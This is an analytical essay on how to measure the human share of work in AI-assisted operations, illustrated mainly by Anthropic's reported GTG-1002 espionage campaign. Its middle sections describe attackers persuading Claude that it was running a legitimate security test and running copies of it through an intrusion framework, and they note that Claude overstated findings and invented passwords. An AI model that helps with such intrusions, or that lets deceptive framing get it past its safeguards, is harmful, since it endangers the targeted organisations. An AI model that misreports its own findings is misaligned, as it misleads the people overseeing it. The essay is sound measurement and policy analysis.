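# Measuring the human share of work in AI-assisted operations

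## What the human share of work means and who needs to know it

People now do a great deal of work with AI systems, including writing software, looking for mathematical proofs, answering customers and sometimes breaking into computer networks. The human share is the part of such work that people do. The public usually hears the AI's share instead, in claims such as "AI did 90% of it". For example, the AI developer Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that attackers had used its model, Claude, for 80–90% of a spying campaign.

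A figure such as ninety percent is incomplete without its measure and its denominator. The measure is what was counted, such as commands, hours or decisions, and the denominator is the total that count is divided by. Someone who includes the weeks of planning before an attack will get a different percentage from someone who leaves them out, though neither has made a mistake.

The same problem arises in mathematics. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) examine recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication, and argue that a percentage split between human and machine "lacks a stable interpretation" until someone specifies what is being measured. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can give very different answers. For example, a short lemma, or auxiliary result, may remove the main obstacle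 to a theorem. Contributions also depend on one another. A person may simplify the problem so that the model can find a lemma, which then lets the person finish the proof.

Tian and Narayanan conclude that the percentage is unnecessary as well as hard to get, and they would rather have researchers describe who did what. That is probably right for readers of a mathematics paper. A description is less useful to someone who has to compare this year with last year or check an operation against a limit set by a rule. They need a number, so it makes sense to keep the percentage and state what it measures.

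### Four families of measure

An operation is a piece of work with a goal, a start and an end that people and AI systems carry out together. A step is one of the units into which somebody divides the operation for counting. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a paper on who contributes what when people work with AI, uses notation borrowed from earlier work by Shao and colleagues. It represents the log of an operation as a sequence of $T$ actions, each labelled $U$ if the user took it or $A$ if the agent did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages.

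Suppose a family asks an AI agent to book a week by the sea, and the family takes 6 of the 60 steps in the log. Counting steps is one way to measure who did the work, and by that measure the human share is 10%.

Time is the best measure for anyone who wants to know who was needed at the keyboard. The booking took two hours, and someone in the family had to attend to it for thirty minutes of that, so the human share by this measure is 25%.

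An observer can work out who made the choices by listing the decisions and weighting each by its consequences. The family chose the town, the week and the budget, while the agent chose the flight and the hotel. If the observer gives the family's choices 70 points out of 100, the human share is 70%.

The remaining question is who made the difference. Answering it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the AI or without the person. There would have been no holiday without the family, but if they hadn't had the agent, they would still have booked much the same week by spending a Sunday afternoon on it.

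Task count, time and weighted decisions are close relatives. Let $h_t$ be 1 if a person took step $t$ and 0 if the agent did, and give each step a weight $w_t$. Then

$$\text{human share}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,h_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the task count. If the weights are minutes, it measures time, but only roughly, because a person may watch while the agent works, and those minutes belong to both. If each decision is weighted by its consequence, it is the decision measure. Someone has to judge how much each decision mattered, and most disagreements about the figure will be about those judgements.

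The counterfactual doesn't fit the formula because it compares whole operations instead of dividing one up. Let $V$ be the value of the result with both parties present, $V_H$ the value with people alone and $V_A$ the value with the AI alone. The AI's contribution is $V-V_H$ and the people's is $V-V_A$. These don't have to add up to $V$. If the operation fails whenever either party is missing, each party's contribution is $V$, and the shares add up to 200%. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much access to an AI system improves a person's results.

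A measurement based on a log misses whatever the log doesn't record. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* counts a goal only if somebody states it in the conversation. This keeps the method checkable, but a family that always goes to the sea and never says so gets less credit for the choice than a family that types it in.

### Capability, autonomy and oversight

People use "automation", "capability" and "autonomy" loosely, and confusing them makes a human share easy to misread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks with less human involvement or none. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whatever its users later allow it to do. Autonomy is how far the deployed system acts without human direction or approval. An agent that takes a thousand steps and waits for a person to approve each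 one has automated the labour but has almost no autonomy.

The family's week away shows that a more capable system can have less autonomy. Their agent can read a contract, compare forty hotels and pay by card, but they make it stop and ask before it pays because a wrong payment is hard to recover. An approval gate is a point like this, where the operation halts until a person allows it to continue. The thermostat in their empty house runs the heating all week with nobody watching. It can do only one thing, and the worst it will probably do is waste some gas.

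The thermostat example comes from *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which traces the confusion to two everyday senses of "autonomous": self-sufficiency, the ability to look after oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than their engineers let them, because a failure would have cost so much. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, in which people give a machine more freedom than its competence warrants.

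In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly argue that developers of current systems can choose how much autonomy to give an agent while holding its capability fixed. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the tools available to the agent. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may process sums all day without supervision.

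Capability may influence autonomy, as Feng and colleagues accept, and people may hand more over to systems that work better. But people can also over-trust a system and grant it more autonomy than its capability makes wise. Even specialists find it hard to keep capability and autonomy separate. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) observe that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and they agree with Feng and colleagues that evaluators should look at how much user involvement an agent requests. Yet they introduce autonomy as an agent's "ability" to operate independently, which is itself a capability.

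Oversight is different from both labour and the number of approvals, so it needs its own definition. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of a process as the extent to which people understand it and exercise informed control over it. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), oversight requires that people can monitor an agent in real time and override it where necessary. A guard with a live screen and a stop button meets the second definition, but doesn't meet the first if they can't follow what is on the screen. The first is more useful for judging the human share of work, because approvals from someone who doesn't understand the work add to the count of human steps without adding control.

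Conversely, a supervisor who steps in once in a thousand steps, at the right moment, does a tiny share of the labour but may provide excellent oversight. An unplanned interruption or correction like this is called an intervention.

### Why autonomy belongs to a deployment

A model's autonomy can be judged only once someone puts it to work. Anthropic describes the autonomy of agents in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the model may stop and ask when it is unsure how to proceed. The user may approve actions one by one, or let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. The product's default settings, which require manual approval of each action, set the starting point. A change in any of these changes how autonomously the same model works.

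Anthropic infers that evaluations before release cannot fully characterise an agent's autonomy. This seems right, at least for tests that involve no user, because they cannot show what the user would do. Feng and colleagues instead define autonomy as the extent to which a developer *designs* an agent to operate without user involvement, so an outsider could in principle establish it from the design before anybody uses the product. That definition suits a buyer choosing between products, who wants to know what the design permits. Somebody reporting on a past operation needs to know what the people in it did, because a user who approves everything unread defeats a design meant to involve them.

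Even a single deployment may be too coarse a unit for measuring the human share of work. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) criticised earlier studies for focusing on the computer rather than on its collaboration with an operator. The board wanted designers to decide explicitly which functions fall to the human and which to the computer, and it noted that the division may vary with the phase of a mission and the level of command. For example, an operator may make every choice in a flight until the aircraft lands itself.

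The human share measured at a firm whose staff let the agent run is therefore a poor guide to the share at a firm that uses the same model under strict approval requirements. The model's supplier may not be able to tell the two apart. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that seems to the company to be working alone may have a person reviewing its output later.

### Who uses the figure

Threat analysts study attacks to tell defenders what to expect. If AI now does most of the work, one crew can attack more targets at once, and defenders should prepare for more attacks. But analysts can't tell from a count of commands whether unskilled crews can now do what only experts could do before. They would need a counterfactual estimate of what the crew could have done without AI.

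AI developers use such figures more formally. Many publish safety frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and they monitor, among other things, the automation of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Chan and colleagues write that a company may have to decide whether human review is keeping pace with the output of AI systems and whether to invest more in safety research and oversight. They don't think any single metric is enough. An increase in both AI use in high-stakes decisions and observed defects in AI-generated work would be a serious concern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report metrics of this kind but have not proposed thresholds at which the metrics would trigger limits.

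According to Chan and colleagues, regulators face decisions about what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement. If the minimum were a task count, a company could easily meet it by having a person click "approve" all day. Anthropic opposes rules that require approval of every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anything safer. A regulator might discount this advice because Anthropic sells the kind of agent that such a rule would slow down. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains much the same view, that people cannot approve each action in a long chain and should instead make structured decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the agent's next action.

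Employers must decide how much of a task to hand over, and whether to stop short of all of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) approaches this by treating a task as uncertainty that somebody has to remove. Random guessing leaves uncertainty $H_{task}$, and acceptable work may leave no more than $H_{req}$. The AI tool gets as far as $H_{AI}$ and the worker does the rest. If work time is proportional to the uncertainty removed, then the worker's time, as a fraction of what the task would take without AI, is

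$$\frac{H_{AI}-H_{req}}{H_{task}-H_{req}}$$

With values of 10 for guessing, 2 for acceptable work and 4 for the AI tool, the worker still puts in a quarter of the original time. The paper's model assumes that AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, since output is hard to measure at the level of single tasks. Bradshaw and colleagues warn against this assumption in particular, because automating part of a job changes the rest of it. The formula has no term for the time the worker in the example may now have to spend checking what the tool did.

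After an AI system causes harm, a court would want to know who set its goal and who switched off any approval gates, and perhaps whether the harm would have happened without those choices. Bradshaw and colleagues, who research human-machine systems, hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and only people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. On their view, a human share of 2% by task count would be a poor defence for somebody who made both choices, though judges may draw the lines differently.

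## Fixing what counts as the operation: one espionage campaign measured several ways

Besides choosing a measure and a denominator, anyone stating a human share has to decide where the operation starts and ends and what counts as one unit of work. They also need to know which work their records leave out.

The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a useful example because the company published some times and lists of steps along with its percentage. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful. Its operators had built a framework, meaning software that divided each intrusion into small jobs, gave them to copies of Claude and kept track of the results.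 People chose the targets. The framework then ran until it reached an approval gate, where a person reviewed the findings.

### One percentage with several totals

In its full report, Anthropic credits the AI with 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" and people with 10 to 20% of "total effort". Because the two ranges add up to 100%, a reader can easily miss that they are shares of different totals. Tactical work means carrying out the attack, while total effort should also include planning and preparation, which people mostly did. Suppose people did 10% of the tactical work and all of the planning and preparation. Their share of total effort would be 20% or less only if planning and preparation took no more than an eighth as much effort as the tactical work. That seems too little for a group that had to write its own software first, so Anthropic probably means something narrower by "total effort"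 than the words suggest.

In a web post about the same campaign, Anthropic wrote that the attackers used AI to perform 80–90% "of the campaign". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes the mismatch and says it is unclear whether the company reworded one claim or made two. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave two more versions when he testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in December 2025. Both appear in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham told the members that the attackers had automated 80 to 90% of "the work that previously required humans to do". His written statement gives the figure as 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, and adds that in the remaining 10 to 20% the operators reviewed Claude's outputs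 and directed the models.

The written version is the most useful of these because it describes the human part. It also implies that the total covers the attack as it ran, excluding the preparation, which is probably the best way to read the figure everywhere else.

People who repeated the figure tended to leave out even this much detail. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that Claude executed 80 to 90% of "the operation". Graham's testimony described one campaign, but LaCasse, in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, reported it as a general forecast that AI agents could automate 80–90% of the human tasks in an effective cyberattack.

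Anthropic bases the estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several a second, which is faster than people can type. The attackers also fed in far more data than Claude wrote back, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information instead of explaining things to a person. These patterns are good evidence that nobody entered the commands one at a time, but they don't establish what share of the work people did. Claude could have received several requests a second at the peak whether people did 5% of the work or 30%, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it derived the percentage from the patterns.

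The day after publishing, the company corrected the web post, which had given the speed as thousands of requests *per second*. The full report has the lower rate, so the error probably didn't affect the estimate.

### Two examples with times attached

The full report also contains two examples that set the AI's hours and tasks beside the operator's minutes and decisions. One covers finding and exploiting a weakness in a target's systems, and the other covers extracting a database. In the exploitation example the AI worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. The lowest possible human share pairs the shortest human time with the longest AI time, and the highest does the reverse:

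$$\frac{2}{2+240}\approx 0.8\%\qquad\qquad\frac{10}{10+60}\approx 14\%$$

The same arithmetic for the database gives 1.4 to 14%.

| | Exploitation | Database extraction |
|---|---|---|
| AI time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Human time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Human share of time, widest range | 0.8–14% | 1.4–14% |
| Human share of time, if short goes with short and long with long | 3.2–4.0% | 4.0–5.3% |
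| AI steps listed | 5 | 9 |
| Approval gates listed | 1 | 1 |
| Human share of steps | 17% | 10% |

The ranges are wide mostly because Anthropic doesn't say which operator times go with which attack times. If a quick attack also took little of the operator's time and a slow one took more, which seems likely, the human share was between 3 and 5% in both examples, well below the 10 to 20% in the headline. People may have been busier in other phases, or Anthropic may not have meant minutes by "effort".

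The calculation also assumes that the human minutes come on top of the AI's hours. If the person worked while the AI was running, the total is the AI's time alone, and the upper figure for exploitation rises from 14% to 17%. The way copies are counted matters more. The framework ran several copies of Claude at once, and Anthropic doesn't say whether four copies working for an hour count as one AI hour or four. If the single hour in the example should count as four, the upper figure drops from 14% to 4%. The calculation also treats a minute of Claude's time as equal to a minute of a person's, though Claude may get far more done in it.

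Counting steps gives different results. In the exploitation example, Anthropic lists five AI tasks and one gate, where the operator reviews the findings and approves the attack, so the human share is one step in six, or 17%. The database example has nine AI steps and one gate, so the human share is 10%. The exploitation stage therefore relied more on people when measured by steps, but the database stage did when measured by time, on the more likely pairing. The step count assumes that all listed items carry equal weight and that reviewing and approving are one step. Counting review and approval separately raises the shares to 29% and 18%, while dividing the AI's tasks more finely would lower them.

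A third method counts only authorisations. The report names three: moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation, using stolen credentials to get further into a network, and deciding what to take and keep. People gave all three, so the human share is 100%. This figure is a little circular, because the list contains only decisions the attackers had reserved for themselves. Claude also made decisions, such as which stolen data had intelligence value. Including these lowers the human share by an amount that depends on the weight given to each decision.

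The total number of human decisions isn't clear. The web post gives "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", where a campaign seems to be an attack on one organisation rather than the whole operation, because in the full report the operators "began campaigns by inputting a target". Thirty complete attacks would need 120 to 180 decisions. Most attempts failed, so the real number must be lower, but it is probably well above six.

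A poorly chosen unit can hide the division of labour completely. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The GTG-1002 campaign used 30 of the catalogued techniques. The median account used 16, but several that the researchers rated low-risk used more than 30, so counting techniques would not have shown that the campaign was unusual. Yet GTG-1002 had the highest possible risk score, 100 out of 100. It stood out because an AI agent chained the techniques together, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

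### Moving the start and the end

All these figures cover only the hours when the attack was running, but people also did a good deal of work before and after. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described some of it in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework," Klein said, and people did it. They also had to connect Claude to the hacking tools it used. According to Graham's written statement, the group also set up a network of many accounts and routed its activity to hide where it came from. People also had to choose thirty targets and persuade Claude that it was helping with a legitimate security test.

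During the attack, the operators had to check what Claude told them because it sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. Graham told Congress that this took up their time. The two to ten minutes in the exploitation example include a review of Claude's findings, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they also include testing them. According to the full report, the group seems to have handed its access to other teams afterwards for longer operations. Nobody outside the group knows how many people those teams had or whether they used AI.

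To see how much the boundary matters, let $a$ be the AI's time on one target, $h$ the operator's time at the gates and $c$ the time spent checking results elsewhere. Let $F$ be the time it took to build the framework and $n$ the number of targets that share this cost. Then

$$\text{human share}=\frac{h+c+F/n}{h+c+F/n+a}$$

If the two timed examples ran one after the other, each at its longest, the AI would work for ten hours and the operator for thirty minutes. With $c$ and $F$ at zero, the human share is 4.8%. Anthropic gives no figures for $c$ or $F$, so the values below are invented. An hour of checking raises the share to 13%. If the framework took 80 hours to build and those hours are divided among all thirty targets, each target adds 2 hours 40 minutes of human work, and the share rises to 29%. If all 80 hours are assigned to one target, the share is 89%.

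The result depends heavily on $n$. Using the framework on three hundred targets would have lowered the human share per target, even if the operators had worked exactly as before. $F$ is almost nothing for a group that downloads a framework. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 built. The people who wrote those frameworks aren't the attackers, so their work would hardly appear in any count.

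The right boundary depends on the question. To estimate how many more organisations the same crew could attack next month, an analyst should leave out the work of building the framework, because the framework already exists. That work should be included when the question is whether a less skilled crew could have carried out the campaign, since it was the part that took skill.

### What Anthropic could see

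Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. If an operator spent an afternoon at another terminal going through stolen files, the company's estimate of the human share is too low. If the attackers also used another developer's model, Anthropic's estimate of the AI share may be too low. Nobody can tell from Claude's logs which error is larger.

Ordinary software complicates the measurement further. The framework kept track of progress and moved the attack from phase to phase, and standard security programs did much of the scanning and testing. This isn't human work in the usual sense, or really the AI's work either. If the human and AI shares must add up to 100%, it has to be counted somewhere, and the AI generally gets the credit if it started the program.

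The working hours in the logs are one clue about the people involved. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and did not work at weekends or, apparently, on a Chinese holiday. Graham mentioned lunch breaks. Anthropic used these habits to help identify the attackers, but they also bear on the human share. An attack that needs a person for ten minutes in four hours could run through lunch. Either this one needed people more often than the timed examples suggest, or nobody wanted to leave it running unattended. The published evidence can't rule out the first explanation, which would make the human share larger than Anthropic's examples imply.

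Sometimes an observer can at least infer that there was work they couldn't see. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator kept reusing the same templates and standing instructions, and Anthropic concluded that most of the planning happened before anyone prompted Claude. A count of prompts and answers would have missed that planning.

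### The objections of November 2025

Security researchers started criticising the report within days, and many complained that they couldn't check it. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let a defender recognise an attack. A specialist who goes by djnn also found little in it that anyone could verify, according to The Stack. Ars Technica reported, and PC Gamer repeated, that Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs.

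Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. That partly answers Beaumont's complaint, since some defenders got what they needed. But it doesn't resolve doubts about the percentage, because an indicator can show that an intruder was in a network but not whether a person or an AI chose the next move. To recompute the 80 to 90% figure, an outsider would need the logs, or at least a list of tasks showing who did each one, and the report has neither.

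Anthropic's figure measures the AI's share of the work, not how often the work succeeded. Tentler also asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got flattery, stonewalling and nonsense, which treats the figure as a success rate. An AI system can do 90% of the work in an operation that mostly fails. Most of the thirty intrusions did fail, and Anthropic itself wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings".

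Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for publishing but noted that nobody outside the company knew how often people had to intervene or which tasks standard tools could have done.

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, likewise said that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. This is the most serious objection to the percentage, because a two-way split between human and AI leaves out ordinary software. If scripts could have done half of what Anthropic credits to Claude, Claude's share of the steps would stay the same, but it would have made much less difference.

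Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks trivial but thought it was new for an AI to run so much of the orchestration. A script can run a scan, but it can't normally interpret an unfamiliar system's response and work out what to try next. This supports Anthropic's claim that something had changed, but it doesn't show that the right figure is 80% rather than 60%.

Mitrokotsa found the 90% hard to believe and called the campaign a "hybrid model", closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Yet she and Anthropic give nearly the same account of who did what, with the AI executing and people supervising the critical decisions. Klein had also told CyberScoop that the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". In AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, Jeff Sims of the security company Infoblox saw an advance towards autonomy but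 said that the key decisions still depended on human reasoning. These people disagree more about whether to call the campaign autonomous than about how the work was divided.

Others questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun worked for a competitor, so his motives can be questioned too, and Anthropic was also admitting that attackers had got past its safeguards. None of this establishes what the human share was, but it is a reason to want the logs.

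### How Anthropic described human involvement in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers many more operations and mostly describes the human part in words rather than numbers. In the least autonomous operations, people used Claude as an engineering assistant, in conversation. In more autonomous ones, Claude ran commands inside victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous, groups of agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little human input, but people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them.

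This is less quotable than a percentage, but it works better for operations with several parts. Anthropic places one group, which it links to Russian espionage, at two points on the range. An average over the whole group would describe neither activity, because a person made each targeting decision in its intrusions, while scheduled jobs renewed its stolen access with no human involvement.

In one case, the report still gives AI's share of the work without defining the work. After breaking into a software provider, criminals stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers and then, in about 34 hours, copied a large set of login tokens. "AI agents performed nearly all of the work," Anthropic writes, without saying whether the work is the copying, the data theft or the whole intrusion. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) applies the phrase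 to the theft from the 200 customers. That may be right, but in Anthropic's text the phrase comes directly after the description of the token copying.

Shao also describes a network of dating apps on which a China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas. The personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Hired workers made the live video calls that helped convince users the service was real. The human share of the work would be close to zero if measured by number of messages, and the video calls would not appear in a log of Claude's messages.

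A low human share is also weak evidence of how much damage an operation did. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate dimensions, and reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

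## Counting tasks and output

Anthropic had to estimate the human share of the espionage campaign from the attackers' use of Claude, but an organisation measuring its own work usually has fuller records. It can list the tasks, rate how much of each one the AI did, and add up the ratings, weighted by task. A cruder method is to check who wrote the output, which is usually code.

### From a task list to a percentage

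The weighted formula for the human share also works when people and AI divide a single task between them. If $a_i$ is the fraction of task $i$ that the AI did, then

$$\text{human share}=1-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a museum produces an audio guide. A curator chooses the exhibits and later checks the facts, while an AI system drafts the script, translates it into four languages and generates the voices. The museum could weight the five tasks equally, by labour hours (how long an experienced person would need to do each by hand) or by cost.

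| Task | Who did it | Labour hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the exhibits | Curator | 6 | €300 |
| Drafting the script | AI | 30 | €5 |
| Checking the facts | Curator | 10 | €500 |
| Translating the script | AI | 80 | €15 |
| Generating the voices | AI | 24 | €20 |
| Human share | 40% (equal weights) | 11% | 95% |

Equal weights need no extra data, which is probably why people use them, but here they make six hours of choosing exhibits count as much as eighty hours of translation. Weighting by labour hours shows how much of the old job the AI has taken over, but somebody has to estimate the hours, and the estimates get worse once nobody does the task by hand. Weighting by cost shows where the money goes. It makes the human share look large because AI work is cheap, and the result changes with prices. If the AI supplier doubled its prices, the human share by cost would fall from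 95% to 91% with no change in the work.

Labour hours are probably the best choice for comparing one year with the next, provided that the estimates stay fixed.

The weights can also reflect the quality of the AI's work. To estimate how much of each occupation Claude can perform, Anthropic weights tasks by their importance in the job and by Claude's success rate. If a quarter of the museum's translation were unusable and the curator redid it, the human share of labour hours would rise from 11% to 24%.

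### Epoch AI's tasks and grades

The arithmetic is easier than agreeing on a list of tasks and a way to rate them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposed both for AI R&D in June 2026.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. O\*NET's closest match to AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an engineer does.

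Epoch AI's researchers divided AI R&D into six categories that follow the research cycle, then into subcategories and finally into more than sixty tasks. The category "Run", for example, covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, and keeping the computer clusters healthy and the service reliable for users. The researchers considered organising the list by stages of training instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared several times. A calculation of shares based on such a list would count the same work more than once.

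They rated each task from 0 to 5:

| Grade | Name | What the AI does | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the driving, and review of everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Making the calls and joining the pieces |
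| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervising, correcting course and approving |
| 5 | Autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The researchers call their ratings "quite subjective". The scale also combines the amount of work the AI does with the kind of control people keep. These usually change together, but if an AI did nearly all of a task under close human direction, a rater would have to choose between "collaborates" and "leads".

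Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because the steps between them aren't equal. A pair of tasks graded 0 and 4 has the same average as a pair graded 2 and 2, although an AI does most of a task only in the first pair. It is safer to report the share of work at or above a given grade $g$. If $r_i$ is the grade of task $i$, that share is

$$S_g=\frac{\sum_{i:\,r_i\ge g} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Epoch AI's list describes how people do AI research now. The researchers point out that AI systems may not need to write a memo summarising key results if they can share the results in some other way. An automated lab might stop doing some of the listed tasks, and there would then be no sensible way to grade them.

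### Anthropic's index of September 2026

Anthropic adopted the scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it released on 17 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The index is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the other two cover oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

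*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic studied the work done by people and AI in model development. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 to list about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped these into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most specific categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks. A separate copy of Claude assigned the grades, acting as the rater model (an AI model that classifies records of work).

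In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

The human share of the work depends on which tasks count as human. Claude led 26% of the work and did large chunks of the work graded "collaborates", which made up at least another 64%. The human share is 74% if a task counts as human until an AI leads it, below 10% if it stops counting as human once an AI does large chunks of it, and 100% if people get credit for every task in which they had more than a little involvement.

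Calculating a single human share with the formula requires a value of $a_i$ for each grade. If the AI does 90% of a task it leads, 50% of a task on which it collaborates and 20% of a task with a lower grade, the human share is about 43%. If those values are 70%, 30% and 10%, the human share is about 62%. All six values are invented, and the scale gives no reason to prefer either set.

What the 26% represents also depends on the weights. If each of the 378 finest categories counts equally, 26% is about 98 categories. If each sampled task counts equally, it is about 3,900 tasks, which could all belong to a few categories with many tasks. Anyone comparing Anthropic's figure with another company's should first check that both used the same weights.

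The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for most choices of weights to explain, but it doesn't mean people stopped doing a quarter of the work. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a modest improvement in the model or a little more trust from the staff could have moved them all into that category.

### Whether the grades are right

With 15,000 randomly chosen tasks, sampling error would be less than one percentage point either way. Grading errors could be much larger, particularly at the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", because so much of the work is just below it. Suppose exactly 90% of the work is at "collaborates" or higher. If the rater model graded a tenth of the truly collaborative tasks as "leads", the true figure for "leads" would be about 19% instead of 26%. If instead a tenth of the tasks it graded "collaborates" should have been "leads",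 the true figure would be about 32%.

The February result is somewhat reassuring. If the rater model habitually graded 10% of lesser work as "leads", the February figure would have been at least 10%, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. This assumes that the company graded both months the same way. The result also doesn't rule out errors that grew over time. If few tasks were near the boundary in February and many were by August, the rater model had more chances to misgrade them.

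A different Anthropic study provides a good example of how to check a model's labels. Anthropic had a model classify Claude Code sessions from their transcripts, then compared the labels with automatic records of whether any lines had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did have code changes. This is good evidence for that label, though it doesn't measure how many code-changing sessions the model missed. It also provides little evidence about the automation grades, because there is no automatic record of whether Claude led a task or collaborated on it.

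For those grades, the natural check is to have people who know the work grade a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The raw rate of agreement can flatter the model. If two raters each gave "leads" to 26% of tasks at random, they would agree on whether Claude led a task 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 80% would give a kappa of only 0.48, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

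Running the same rater model again would test its consistency but would not reveal a constant bias toward high scores. Using Claude to grade Claude's role carries a similar risk, since both copies may apply the same mistaken definition of leading a task. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists two requirements for outside verification of the index: a common method, and a check of the rater model by a third party or by another company's model. A third party with access to the staff would provide the stronger check, because another company's model would still be reading the same documents.

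Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor metrics such as this one and could also look for work that was never recorded, which no rater can correct for. If two researchers settle the direction of a project over lunch and one then asks Claude in writing to run the experiments, only the experiments are likely to be in the sample.

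### Who wrote the code

Counting code avoids graded judgements, and companies can do it automatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's leadership puts the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. If the shares were exactly 80% and 90%, the human share would be twice as large under the narrower definition of code.

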